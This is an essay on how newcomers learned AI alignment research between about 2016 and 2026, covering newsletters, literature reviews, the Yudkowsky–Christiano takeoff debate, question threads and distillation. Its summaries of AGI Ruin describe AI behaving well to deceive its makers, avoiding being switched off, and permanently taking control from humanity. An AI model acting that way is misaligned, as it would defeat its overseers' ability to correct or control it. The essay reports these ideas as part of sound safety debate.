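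Established researchers also had trouble keeping up. In a survey that began in March 2022, a team building AI tools for alignment work got 22 responses, about half from people who published mainly on the Alignment Forum. Some respondents felt there were too many papers and posts to read, and one wanted help checking whether an idea already existed under another name. Another skipped most of what appeared on the Forum and followed a few people they trusted. That is a reasonable shortcut, but beginners can't use it because they don't yet know whom to trust.

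### Larks's yearly reviews

Larks wrote a review for donors each December from 2016 to 2021. He went through what AI safety organisations had published that year and compared it with their budgets, much as a financial analyst compares companies. Readers found other uses for the reviews from the start. One comment on the first, *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, recommended it to anyone who wanted an overview of the research at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

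Larks wrote the 2021 review to bring someone who had ignored the field all year up to date. He gave many papers a short paragraph and a searchable topic tag, often adding a frank opinion. He admired a paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda on a system that learns by imitation, but complained that it was hard to see why it mattered. The accompanying forum post explained that the work addressed the inner alignment problem, in which trained systems develop objectives of their own, but the paper never used the usual term for such systems. When Andrew Critch argued that competition between AI companies could push humans out, Larks objected that fierce competition normally benefits customers. He encoded his own donation decision with a simple letter substitution so that readers could make up their minds first.

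Larks also saw a drawback in Shah's practice of politely ignoring weak papers. It avoids quarrels, but each reader then has to discover separately that the papers are weak. Larks had met people he respected who admired work he considered pointless, and had learned only by chance that others thought little of work he admired. Newcomers without the right friends would waste the most time. Even so, he mostly followed the convention, partly because he disliked conflict.

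The reviews had other limits as a guide for beginners. Larks arranged them by organisation, and he recommended Jacob Steinhardt's overview, which was arranged by topic, to people who wanted to contribute technically. Judging groups by their past output favoured older ones. Larks also had conflicts of interest he could not fully disclose, and told readers to assume these might affect his view of any organisation.

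### After the summer of 2022

The newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, but Shah, by then at DeepMind, had not sent an issue for several months. In early July he apologised for the gap, explaining that he had been very busy and a bit tired of writing it. He meant to resume, though perhaps not weekly. Issue 173, on recent language models from DeepMind, followed later that month. It was still the newest episode on the *Alignment Newsletter* podcast's list in April 2026.

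Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* on 30 August that he would also stop writing his yearly reviews. He said that they took a lot of time, that his conflicts of interest had multiplied, and that large funders had left small donors with few useful choices. One reader replied on *Larks's shortform*, the LessWrong copy of the notice, that they had never cared about the donation advice. They had valued the reviews as a starting point for beginners, who could get a good overview by picking a dozen interesting papers from each one. Larks later wrote that the work had become somewhat painful and that he had never known how many people it helped. Shah had been similarly unsure of the newsletter's value.

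Several people took over parts of the job. Hendrycks co-wrote the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which covered machine-learning research, and Quintin Pope posted roundups of alignment papers, both listed under the Alignment Forum's *Newsletters* tag. Another series summarised the week's posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum until its writer took a new job and paused it, as *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* explained. Occasional overviews covered the field more broadly, such as *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* in 2022 and *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* in 2023. By March 2026, *Media channels*, a directory of AI safety newsletters and other media, listed *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in which the Anthropic researcher Johannes Gasteiger chose and summarised the most interesting papers each month.

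## Asking questions and learning from public comment threads

Newsletters and reviews reported what researchers had concluded. In the comments under posts, newcomers could watch researchers argue and, on LessWrong, ask questions themselves.

Comment threads let readers see the objections that changed a piece of writing and the points its writer or critics conceded, which published papers rarely show. A late example is the discussion under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), which looks back at one of the arguments described below. The post described Yudkowsky as surrounded by people who had predicted the course of AI better than he had. One commenter objected that this was "basically just Paul" (Christiano), but withdrew the phrase after another replied that they had agreed with Christiano at the time and had said so. The post's author also promised to remove a section after a reader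 argued that it misunderstood Yudkowsky.

### How suddenly would powerful AI arrive?

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky had a series of long text chats with researchers from other groups, mainly Ngo and Christiano. MIRI posted the logs on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and its own blog, and left them "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The series ended with an open discussion on LessWrong.

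In one of these logs, from the night of 14 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what the world would look like in the last years before superintelligent AI. Christiano had predicted a "slow takeoff" in a 2018 essay. He expected world output to double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

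Christiano expected AI to become useful in small steps, including in AI research, mainly because people do not pass up large profits. He argued that if some sum could buy an AI able to take over the world, half that sum could have bought one able to transform the economy six months earlier, and somebody would have spent it. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

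Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can make an enormous difference to results. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain, but they have nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Similarly, the reaction in a nuclear reactor dies away if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, but grows if each leads to 1.001.

Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee example in his essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because the human case, however it came about, proves that a small addition to a brain can produce a huge range of abilities. He saw no reason to assume that AI developers would never stumble on something similar. He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics, because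 regulation would hold it back. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little if approval takes years.

The conversation then turned to how anyone could test their views. Yudkowsky had said that events kept surprising people who believed in smooth progress, and Christiano asked what Yudkowsky himself predicted. They took Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, as a test case. Christiano guessed that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it had stagnated for five years or if most programmers had adopted it within two. That gave them little to bet on, and Christiano argued that a view that makes no distinctive predictions should not get credit for predicting well. He had also thought that Yudkowsky's view implied sudden, hugely profitable products, but he learned from the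 exchange that it did not, because of regulation.

This is a hard log to start with. MIRI's background reading for the series includes three books. One reader worked through the series by making a table with columns for a summary, their own thoughts and things to look up (Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*). Another reader finished two of the Yudkowsky–Christiano logs and asked why the disagreement mattered, since both men seemed to think that alignment was hard and dangerous and to differ only about the period just before the end. It was a good question, and the following summer's argument helped to answer it.

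### The bet that came out of the comments

Christiano and Yudkowsky kept looking for evidence that would favor one of their views over the other. In October, according to their log, Yudkowsky posted a link that he counted as an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he pointed to EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, and thought that it refuted Christiano's view if the report was true.

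Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found something to bet on in the LessWrong comments in November. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A reader mentioned that a forecasting site put the chance of something similar at about 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano, who had competed in the olympiad, started at 4%. After going through ten past contests problem by problem, he decided that a very good theorem-proving program could plausibly win gold in two of them and might just manage it in four more. He wrote that he deserved to lose some points for his first answer, and raised it to 8%.

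Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms in February, along with a way of keeping score. The winner's credit depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever actually happened, measured in bits, where one bit stands for a factor of two:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

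Yudkowsky stood to gain more because both men thought a machine was unlikely to win a gold medal at the olympiad, and he had given it the higher chance. Christiano first suggested that one bit should double the weight people gave Yudkowsky's opinion relative to his own. A commenter thought this was far too much for a question neither man had studied carefully. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. Another commenter, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad and served on the jury of a harder contest, explained in detail which kinds of problem a machine would find easy. A beginner would have had trouble finding such an expert elsewhere, let alone for free.

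AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. He had written beforehand that losing would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on whether progress is smooth where companies invest heavily. One commenter admitted in 2025 to having "lost track" of the ideas behind the original disagreement. A newcomer who followed the whole exchange could see how to draw a testable prediction from a dispute about the distant future, and that one such test settles little of the dispute.

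### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, 43 numbered points on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He called it a poorly organised list of rants. He wrote it for readers who already knew that an AI can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal ("orthogonality"), and that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off ("instrumental convergence"). He told anyone who did not know these ideas to find another introduction.

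Yudkowsky thought people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but that the first serious failure with a powerful enough system would leave no chance to try again. Developers can safely train and test only systems too weak to kill them, so they have to hope that whatever they get right in those systems will carry over to much stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubted it would. Some problems appear only in capable systems, such as behaving well in order to deceive their makers. If deception emerges about halfway through the natural sequence of such problems, around half of them will appear only after systems have started to hide things.

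Yudkowsky also argued that a careful developer could not stay safe by building only weak systems, because somebody else would soon build a strong one. He concluded that the first developers to build a strong system would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He was not recommending this, only showing how powerful the AI would have to be, and he thought any AI that could do it would be dangerous.

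Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's view, including that powerful AI might well take control away from humanity permanently. But he thought Yudkowsky conflated two claims about the "first critical try". Christiano accepted that people could not recover from a failure at that point, but not that they could learn little about alignment before then. He argued that they could experiment on weaker systems and use those systems to help with the research. He also saw no need for a single pivotal act, because well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for instance by improving safety research and giving convincing demonstrations of the risk. He found the reasoning about the goals of advanced AI too sloppy to support Yudkowsky's confidence.

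The first criticism is a little unfair to the list, in which Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two men disagreed about how much of that information would still hold for stronger ones, which depends on how suddenly AI improves. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers need methods that still work after each small step. If there is a sudden jump, everything they have learned may fail at once. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the list suggested that once people agreed on takeoff speed, they had little left to disagree about.

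Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still arguing over this. One side held that methods that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, don't need to work on the newest models, as long as developers have methods good enough to get from each model to the next. The other side answered that this relies on the AI not doing anything drastic before its developers update their defences. One commenter reported that Christiano now put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own definition, at only 40%.

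Reading Yudkowsky's and Christiano's posts together could teach a newcomer the useful habit of taking a frightening conclusion apart and asking which step each person rejects. Neither post was enough alone. One EA Forum reader thought Christiano's was closer to the truth and was sad that it lacked the force of Yudkowsky's.

### The thread for "dumb" questions

One LessWrong user had several questions after reading *AGI Ruin* but did not dare to ask them, because they disliked conflict, found Yudkowsky intimidating and did not want to look uninformed. They also felt expected to do a lot of background reading first, which they had no time for. So in June 2022 they opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* for anyone in the same position.

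Under its rules, nobody had to search for an answer before asking. People could ask questions they could already answer, or pass on questions they had heard elsewhere. The author pointed out that this let anyone ask an embarrassing question without admitting it was their own. Objections were welcome in a polite form such as "but what about XYZ?" People who answered were not to insult anyone or scold anyone for not having done the reading, and the author preferred a direct answer to a bare link. The author also asked readers to avoid downvoting questions, even when the person asking looked like a troll.

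One person asked why people assume that an advanced AI would act to maximise a utility function, an assumption that Shah had already questioned in *Value Learning*. The questioner wrote that humans are intelligent but do not seem to work like that, and neither do large organisations. More than 20 replies followed, giving several different answers.

One argument in these threads was that an AI with any goals at all would reach them more reliably if it turned itself into a maximiser. Somebody asked why people and countries do not do the same. Another commenter said that an agent without consistent preferences is open to a "money pump". For example, if an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it has the fruit it started with and less money. The commenter thought that an AI that could not notice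 and repair this weakness was not the kind to worry about.

A third person claimed that all existing machine-learning systems are utility maximisers, because training adjusts them to do as well as possible on some measure. This is misleading, because training optimises something but the finished system need not. Another commenter raised this doubt, and somebody else pointed out that the description fits any behaviour if the thing being maximised can change from moment to moment, which was also Shah's objection.

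The questioner got quick, friendly and mostly thoughtful replies, but no indication of which were right. A beginner who stopped at the third answer would have learned something false and missed both the later correction and the evidence that the experts had not settled the question.

Answers came from whoever happened to be reading. One person recommended 80,000 Hours' careers advice, then disclosed that they worked there. Another slightly reworded the question about maximisers and added it to Stampy, a bank of questions and answers built by volunteers working with Robert Miles.

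### The threads that followed

A second thread, for half-baked ideas about AI safety, opened on 23 June. A commenter in the first thread had asked whether question threads should be regular, since new people would always have questions but a single page would grow enormous. Miles's team took up the idea with a roughly monthly series, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, and kept the main rule that people could ask without searching first. The team also reused the questions and answers for Stampy, which made good sense because each month's thread soon dropped out of sight. By the following April, the EA Forum edition was directing readers to a public version of Stampy at AISafety.info, and the series continued in May.

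The later threads drew a wide mix of people. One person asked in April how to convince a stranger in one minute that AI safety matters, and another asked for the quickest way to learn about AI policy online. Some of the people who used the threads were not beginners. In one thread on the EA Forum, a sceptic asked why alignment researchers had such "faith" that aligning an AI with billions of people who disagree with each other would be easy once they could align it with one person's values.

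### Silence, deference and despair

Outside these threads, a newcomer could easily get no answer. Of six consecutive posts on LessWrong on 15 June 2022, five received between 5 and 22 comments, and the sixth, a technical post, received none. Among the five was one person's account of applying for a job at MIRI, which received 17. Many more people can comment on a job application than on mathematics, but six posts are far too few to establish a reply rate.

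Deference to well-known researchers could also discourage people from speaking up. One reader of *AGI Ruin* had thought of pivotal acts before but kept quiet, partly because they presumed that people better at mathematics and philosophy were working on the question in private. The reader wondered whether keeping quiet had been a dereliction of duty. Someone replied that the group of leading researchers was tiny and overstretched, so obvious things easily went undone.

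Deference could also lead people to the wrong answer. In 2026, a commenter who had spent a lot of time reading Yudkowsky and MIRI said that trusting their own understanding of those writings would have led them to make bad predictions. Anyone who had trusted Christiano about the mathematics olympiad would have been wrong too. Beginners did better when they could see two respected people disagree, because they had to think about the reasons.

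The tone put some people off. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his comments on Christiano's essay were not calm, and said he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. In the chat that followed, Christiano wrote that he could not tell whether Yudkowsky did not understand him, was not trying to, or was being annoying for effect. They continued for another hour and a half, which suggests that the bluntness bothered them less than it might have bothered an onlooker. Some users objected to careless language. When someone in the June thread used Facebook's AI laboratory as the example of a reckless developer, another commenter told them to stop, because its researchers were well-meaning people whom the field needed to reach. Yudkowsky had used the same example throughout *AGI Ruin*. When one LessWrong user was angry with Yudkowsky, another advised them not to let it turn into resentment, and added that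 few other places for serious discussion were so open to harsh criticism.

The content of *AGI Ruin* was probably more discouraging than its tone. Yudkowsky wrote that the field was making no real progress and that its problems were out of reach. He added that studying his list could not make readers core researchers, because that took the ability to write it unprompted. But he allowed that talented people in their twenties who had done the reading had a better chance than most. One commenter treated the list as the first draft of a plan and urged readers to say exactly where they disagreed.

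In the June thread, one commenter quoted Yudkowsky's claim that no AI could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop all the others, and asked how anyone could be so sure of a negative. Another, who trained language models for a living and was in their late thirties with children to support, asked how to help without starting a new career. People suggested in reply careers advisers and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

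## Writing explanations of other people's research

A newcomer who had understood a difficult post could help later readers by explaining it. People on the two sites called this distillation. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asked for people to do it as a job.

Wentworth thought that many technical researchers were bad or mediocre at explaining their ideas, and that explaining took a lot of time even for those who did it fairly well. His example was a result of his own about abstraction, the way people describe something by a few facts and ignore the rest. He argued that those facts can be defined equivalently as information repeated in many parts of a system or as information that still matters far away from it. Explaining the result took so much work that his post came out about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics.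 Even then he didn't think much of the explanation, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller chooses published research and explains it alone, adding the motivation, new examples and the intuition behind the argument. His example was Robert Miles, whose YouTube videos explain technical results, though for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their ideas. This saves the researchers time, and a good example can also help someone who is still working on the problem. Wentworth cited Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of Christiano's and of Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher.

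Both jobs require someone who can think of examples while reading or discussing mathematics, and who can write or draw clearly. Wentworth also wanted distillers to do most of the work of closing the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither had to make much effort. An adjunct must also write quickly and often, without being a perfectionist, while an independent distiller has to manage with little help.

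Wentworth advised would-be independent distillers to pick some research, explain it and use the results as samples in a grant application, though he noted that good samples might take practice. Adjuncts had to start by finding a researcher who wanted them. He said that simply asking worked surprisingly well, and that people who wanted to prove themselves first could explain some of the researcher's public work or interview the researcher about it.

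Some researchers wanted this help. One replied that they were looking for distillers and happy to pay. Wentworth listed which of his own posts he most wanted explained, but refused to offer prizes because he didn't want the administrative work. A member of the LessWrong team featured the call on the site and suggested that newcomers could also improve its topic pages on AI.

### Research debt

The sites had borrowed the idea from *Research Debt*, an essay by the machine-learning researchers Olah and Carter (2017), who compared learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Each generation of researchers adds stones to the top, and people come to see the climb as a rite of passage, although somebody could have built a staircase. Olah and Carter used "research debt" to mean the undone work of explaining and tidying up ideas.

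They gave a rough formula for the effort needed in a group of *N* people who all want to follow one another's work. Each person explains their own ideas once but has to understand everyone else's, so the effort per person is about *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the work of explaining and *b* is the work of understanding one colleague. Putting more effort into explaining reduces *b*. Suppose an extra hour of explaining saves each reader ten minutes. The four readers in a group of five save 40 minutes between them, which is less than the extra hour, but the readers in a group of 50 save more than eight hours. If people in a growing field keep explaining badly, they eventually cannot follow each other and retreat into specialities.

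Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saved about 28 hours in total. Alignment writers had far fewer readers. If the only readers were the roughly 300 technical staff estimated for 2022, an explanation that took 300 hours to write would have to save each of them an hour to make up for the time spent writing it. An explanation of difficult mathematics could plausibly save that much, but an explanation of an ordinary post is less likely to.

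Olah and Carter also thought that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. They concluded that the field could not leave the work to less skilled non-experts. In their experience, many people wanted to do it but had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models, because other researchers did not regard it as a real contribution. The essay appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped to found partly to change this. The journal's editors suspended it in July 2021, nine months before Wentworth's call. The problem persisted, and Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) looked to new software to close what it called a "comprehension gap".

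The LessWrong team had been thinking about distillation since at least 2019, when *Gathering thoughts on Distillation* proposed that users flag long posts and meandering comment threads, that volunteers summarise them, and that the original writers mark which summaries represented their views fairly. One commenter said this would be hard because discussions often just stopped, and nobody could summarise how a disagreement had ended without knowing whether someone had changed their mind or merely given up. Another had found past distillations extremely helpful, but suspected that this was because people wrote them only when the subject was important and they knew they would do it well, which might change if the practice spread. A member of the team hoped that votes would separate good distillations from mediocre ones.

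*Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020), the Alignment Forum's page on the topic, quoted Olah's essay and defined distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand. *Distillation and research debt* (Lizka, 2022) recommended the essay to EA Forum readers about three weeks before Wentworth's call.

### Finite factored sets, before and after

*Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (Kehrenberg, 2022), one of the better-received distillations, explained a mathematical framework that Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had introduced in May 2021. The framework is a method for inferring from data which of two things comes first. Judea Pearl's standard approach represents causes as arrows between variables, but someone has to choose the variables. Garrabrant wanted a method that considers every variable one could define. Ten months after he introduced the framework,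 others had still written little about it, so Kehrenberg wrote up his own attempts to use it.

The framework starts from factoring a set. In his long introduction, Garrabrant defines a factorisation as a set of nontrivial partitions for which a particular function is a bijection, a perfect one-to-one matching. He then restates this more plainly, saying that whichever part one chooses from each partition, exactly one element lies in all the chosen parts. This would be clear to a mathematician but not to many other readers.

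*Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) began with coloured shapes. A partition is a property, such as colour, that sorts things into groups. Colour and shape together factor a set made up of a blue square, an orange square, a blue circle and an orange circle, because each combination of colour and shape picks out exactly one object. They would not factor the set if the orange circle were missing. The factors must also be "nontrivial", which means that a property shared by every object is left out, just as people do not count 1 among the factors of 6. After most new ideas, Wache set a small exercise and left a gap before the answer.

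Two further definitions connect the shapes to time. The "history" of a property is the set of factors needed to work it out. Property A comes before property B if B's history contains all of A's history and at least one other factor. Two properties are "orthogonal" if their histories share no factors, and Garrabrant proved that this matches independence in statistics, where knowing one thing gives no information about the other.

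Wache then applied the method to an experiment that produces two bits, X and Y.

| X | Y | Probability | Do the bits differ? (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | no |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 81% | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | no |

1. X and Y are related. X is 0 in 10% of all cases, but in only 1 case in 82 when Y is 0. From this alone, X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both.
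2. Now consider Z, which records whether the bits differ. They match in 10% of all cases. They also match in 10% of cases when X is 0 (1 in 10) and when X is 1 (9 in 90). So X and Z are independent.
3. X and Z can therefore serve as the factors. Working out Y requires both of them, while working out X requires only X. The history of X is part of the history of Y, so X comes before Y.

Two independent switches, each on 90% of the time, would produce these numbers if Y recorded whether they disagree. Both would be on in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases.

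A LessWrong reader was unconvinced and wrote a short program that chose Y first and then X, yet produced the same table. Wache agreed that it did, but pointed out that it worked only with exactly those probabilities. When Y was 1, the program set X to 1 half the time, and if it had done so two-thirds of the time, X and Z would no longer have been independent. If X and Z come first, they are independent whatever the probabilities. The method therefore assumes that independence in the data is not a coincidence. Another reader doubted that anyone could assume this about Z, a variable constructed for the purpose. Wache conceded that a theorem usually cited in support did not cover this case.

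Readers also found mistakes, including an arithmetic error and a more serious one in an argument that no hidden third variable could be causing both bits. Wache had assumed that X and Y would determine the value of any such variable. A commenter pointed out that a fire could cause both smoke from a kitchen window and screams from the same house, but someone who noticed both still could not be certain of a fire. Wache replaced the argument with a better one, but the error would probably have stayed in a private set of notes.

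A member of LessWrong's staff featured Wache's post and explained how it had helped. The exercises clarified the definitions, the pictures led the staff member to think of a factored set as a many-dimensional box, and the connection to Pearl's work was easier to see. The pictures helped less towards the end, and the staff member understood the part on causes less well. On the sites' topic page for *Finite Factored Sets*, Wache's post has 174 points and an estimated reading time of 12 minutes, while Garrabrant's first post has 148 points and takes 24. Votes from different years are hard to compare, and Wache's post is shorter partly because it leaves out the definition of conditional orthogonality, which Garrabrant's central theorem relies on.

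Wentworth had put motivation and intended applications first on his list of what an independent distiller could add. Wache had not looked closely at what the framework could do for alignment and mentioned possible uses only in a sentence near the end. A reader could therefore follow the two-bit example and still not know why an alignment researcher should care. One person who summarised the post in a paragraph guessed that factored sets might make AI systems more interpretable, and was told that this was not really what they were about.

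### A contest, a course and surveys of the field

Wache's post came out of a workshop that Wentworth ran at SERI MATS, as the MATS training programme was then called. By then, other people had organised their own distillation projects.

Wentworth's call inspired a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, to run a contest in the spring of 2022. Any university student could enter by explaining a paper or post on AI safety, and prizes went up to $2,500. The organisers received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting duplicates. Two judges from a panel of five people who worked on alignment scored each entry on depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Because some judges were stricter than others, the organisers divided each score by that judge's average.

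Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won with an explanation of Wentworth's "selection theorems", a programme for studying what kinds of agent tend to arise. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with one on adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Fifteen others won $250 or $500, one of them because of an error in the record of the scores. About a third of the entries won money, but the judges mostly compared them with each other, so that share is little evidence of their quality.

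The organisers cared at least as much about finding people as about the explanations. The contest took them and their helpers roughly 130 to 150 hours, which the lead organiser thought worthwhile if it led a few more students into AI safety. After getting feedback from Wentworth, the organiser reported that the winner, out of 48 entrants, was at about the right level to start training at SERI MATS, which is encouraging for a student but still only the start of training.

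Callum McDougall, one of the $500 winners, later led a course with Jonas Hallgren. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) described a six-week trial starting in mid-September, with three to five groups of three or four people, each with a facilitator. Applicants needed to have finished the AGI Safety Fundamentals course or have equivalent knowledge. Participants would discuss what makes a distillation useful in the first week and study how successful researchers write in the second. They would spend the next three weeks working through a piece of research and explaining it, and the last week reviewing which of their ideas about good explanation had held up. Hallgren and McDougall admitted they were not sure what made a distillation great. They had already rebuilt the course from scratch on Wentworth's advice.

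Some newcomers summarised the whole field instead of a single result. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published in August 2022, described each research group's work and the reasons for it, and added the writers' opinions. They expected to have got some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them. Inviting corrections was sensible because many of the people described read the forums and could point out misunderstandings. The survey also showed beginners how the different lines of research compared, which the recommended sequences did not.

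### Who benefited

Several people who replied to Wentworth disliked the word "distillation". In chemistry it means removing everything inessential until the result is very concentrated, but a dense proof is already concentrated, and readers need more examples and the same point made in several ways. One researcher said that "dilution & blending" would be closer. Another reader found the term off-putting and asked why alignment needed its own name for writing, teaching and explaining. The organisers of the practicum had added to the problem by using the word too broadly. A commenter on their announcement had understood it to mean presenting one existing piece of work more clearly, but the organisers' examples included posts that drew on many sources, which seemed no different from well-written original research. Hallgren and McDougall's side answered with a broader definition, any work that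 reinterprets existing research in a new light, and introduced new terms for its types.

A more substantial objection was that explaining is part of research. One researcher pointed out that people doing original work also start out confused, and may not write down how they gradually became less so. Someone trying to explain a result may also discover that it is wrong. This fits what happened in the comments on Wache's post, where an attempt to explain the method exposed an assumption that neither side could fully justify. A mathematician added that researchers should not get used to leaving the explaining to others. But this objection does not much weaken Wentworth's case. Even if researchers ought to explain themselves better, his own two months' work shows that some who try will still be slow.

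People also disagreed about who could distill research. One commenter thought that many aspiring researchers would never be good enough to do very effective research but might do more good as distillers. Olah and Carter would have doubted this, since they thought distilling took just as much creativity and understanding as research. Even Xu, whom Wentworth held up as a model adjunct, had reportedly taken up distillation in order to do research later. Wentworth expected many people to follow that path, though he thought long-term specialists would become better at explaining.

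The most direct criticism of the new projects came in May 2022, when *How to get people to produce more great exposition* argued that encouragement and prizes work only if plenty of people already know how to explain things well. It argued that almost nobody could do so reliably, and that relying on these methods would produce a lot of mediocre explanations. It proposed studying explanation as a science instead, an idea the same writer developed in *Exposition as science*. Wentworth broadly agreed, saying that his call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but that it had not dealt with the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about prizes if funders could pick out the few excellent explainers, whose work is easy to find and read. The main danger was that readers would wrongly think they had understood, which they could check by trying to use what they had learned.

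An alignment researcher wrote under the same post that most of the distillations they had seen on the site, including many of their own, had been useful exercises for the writer but "completely useless for most other people". A LessWrong moderator later reached a similar but milder view. The moderator thought that the "distillation wave" had produced some great work but many weak pieces, and had begun to flinch at seeing "distillation" in a title. Beginners naturally write explanations to learn, and most are not yet skilled. The moderator did not blame Wentworth, who had asked for distillers, but contests and training programmes had produced distillations, mostly by people who did not intend to specialise.

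These impressions come from a few experienced readers, who were not the people most in need of an easy explanation. But they match what the commenter predicted in 2019 and the accounts of people who wrote explanations themselves. The researcher who had objected to separating explanation from research began in the field by working on unoriginal teaching material for a few months, and called it a great way to learn. They had recently spent much of five months on another writing project and suspected that they had learned more from it than any reader would.

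Writing a distillation was therefore a good way for a beginner to study, even if nobody else read it, but making it useful to readers took extra work. One reply to Wentworth's call suggested borrowing a method from software design, in which the writer sits beside someone from the intended audience as they read the draft, asks them to think aloud, and notes where they get stuck. The judges of the student contest could not serve as such readers because they all already worked on alignment.

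## Who could post, and how work reached the Alignment Forum

Anyone with an account could publish an explanation or an original idea on LessWrong. A newcomer needed someone else's approval to get it onto the Alignment Forum as well, and until August 2021 few people knew how to ask for it. The review queue that opened that month closely followed a plan that an administrator had drafted while answering a complaint from a PhD student who had applied for membership three times without a reply.

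### Waiting for promotion

When the team tested the site in July 2018, a few administrators chose the members. According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, the administrators could also tag a particularly good LessWrong comment so that it appeared on the Forum. The commenter could then vote there, but could not necessarily post. Once the finished site opened, members could promote other people's work too.

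Most newcomers posted on LessWrong and waited for someone to move their work to the Alignment Forum. Comments moved fairly easily, because a member's reply on the Forum automatically brought the original comment with it. Fewer people could move posts. At one time only eight could, though other members could press a button to suggest one. One person with this power said they used it "pretty haphazardly" and were not sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before it was published.

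This annoyed a LessWrong user who had one post on the Forum and thought several of their other posts belonged there more. When a post stayed on LessWrong, the user could not tell whether every moderator had read and rejected it or nobody had opened it. An administrator thought it more likely that nobody had opened it. The user wanted to know how promotion worked or have more control over it. Otherwise, they wanted the team to remove all of the user's work from the Forum, so that visitors would not judge the user by an arbitrary selection.

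The other route was to apply for membership through a short form on the site. According to the form, the Forum accepted very few new members and recommended LessWrong instead, but applicants could link to their technical work for the administrators to consider in future. Applications occasionally succeeded. Before one of MIRI's summer programmes, an administrator went through the old applications and approved three or four people. One of them then had to ask the administrator why they had been approved, because other people wanted to know how to get in.

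### Three applications without a reply

In August 2020, a PhD student who worked on interpretability began a review of recent research in the field. Owen Shen, a member of the Alignment Forum, joined the project, and they finished it in April 2021, with summaries of 70 papers. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021) is the student's account of what happened between those dates.

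The student applied twice in 2020, adding details about their research and their PhD the second time, and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested that they post the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it to the Forum. They declined, since Shen could post it on the Forum himself. The student applied a third time, explained the collaboration, and again got no reply. The week before they published, Shen wrote to a moderator again, and the student finally learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them.

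Shen published the review from his account. The site listed the student as a co-author, but the student could not answer comments on the Forum, so Shen handled the comments, corrections and updates. A moderator had offered to promote any comments the student wrote under the LessWrong copy, which the student agreed would have solved that problem. A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed the student's chances of membership. The moderator said no, then explained that nobody was responsible for admitting members and that the team would be too busy to look into it for a few weeks. The student then decided to complain in public.

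They had four concerns:

- The Forum was losing useful contributions by shutting people out.
- Other AI researchers, many of whom already thought of AI safety as a fringe subject, would take it less seriously if they found out.
- LessWrong was a strange entrance, because many people who care about AI safety have no interest in rationality.
- LessWrong's reputation might draw AI safety into the culture war and make it as politically divisive as climate change.

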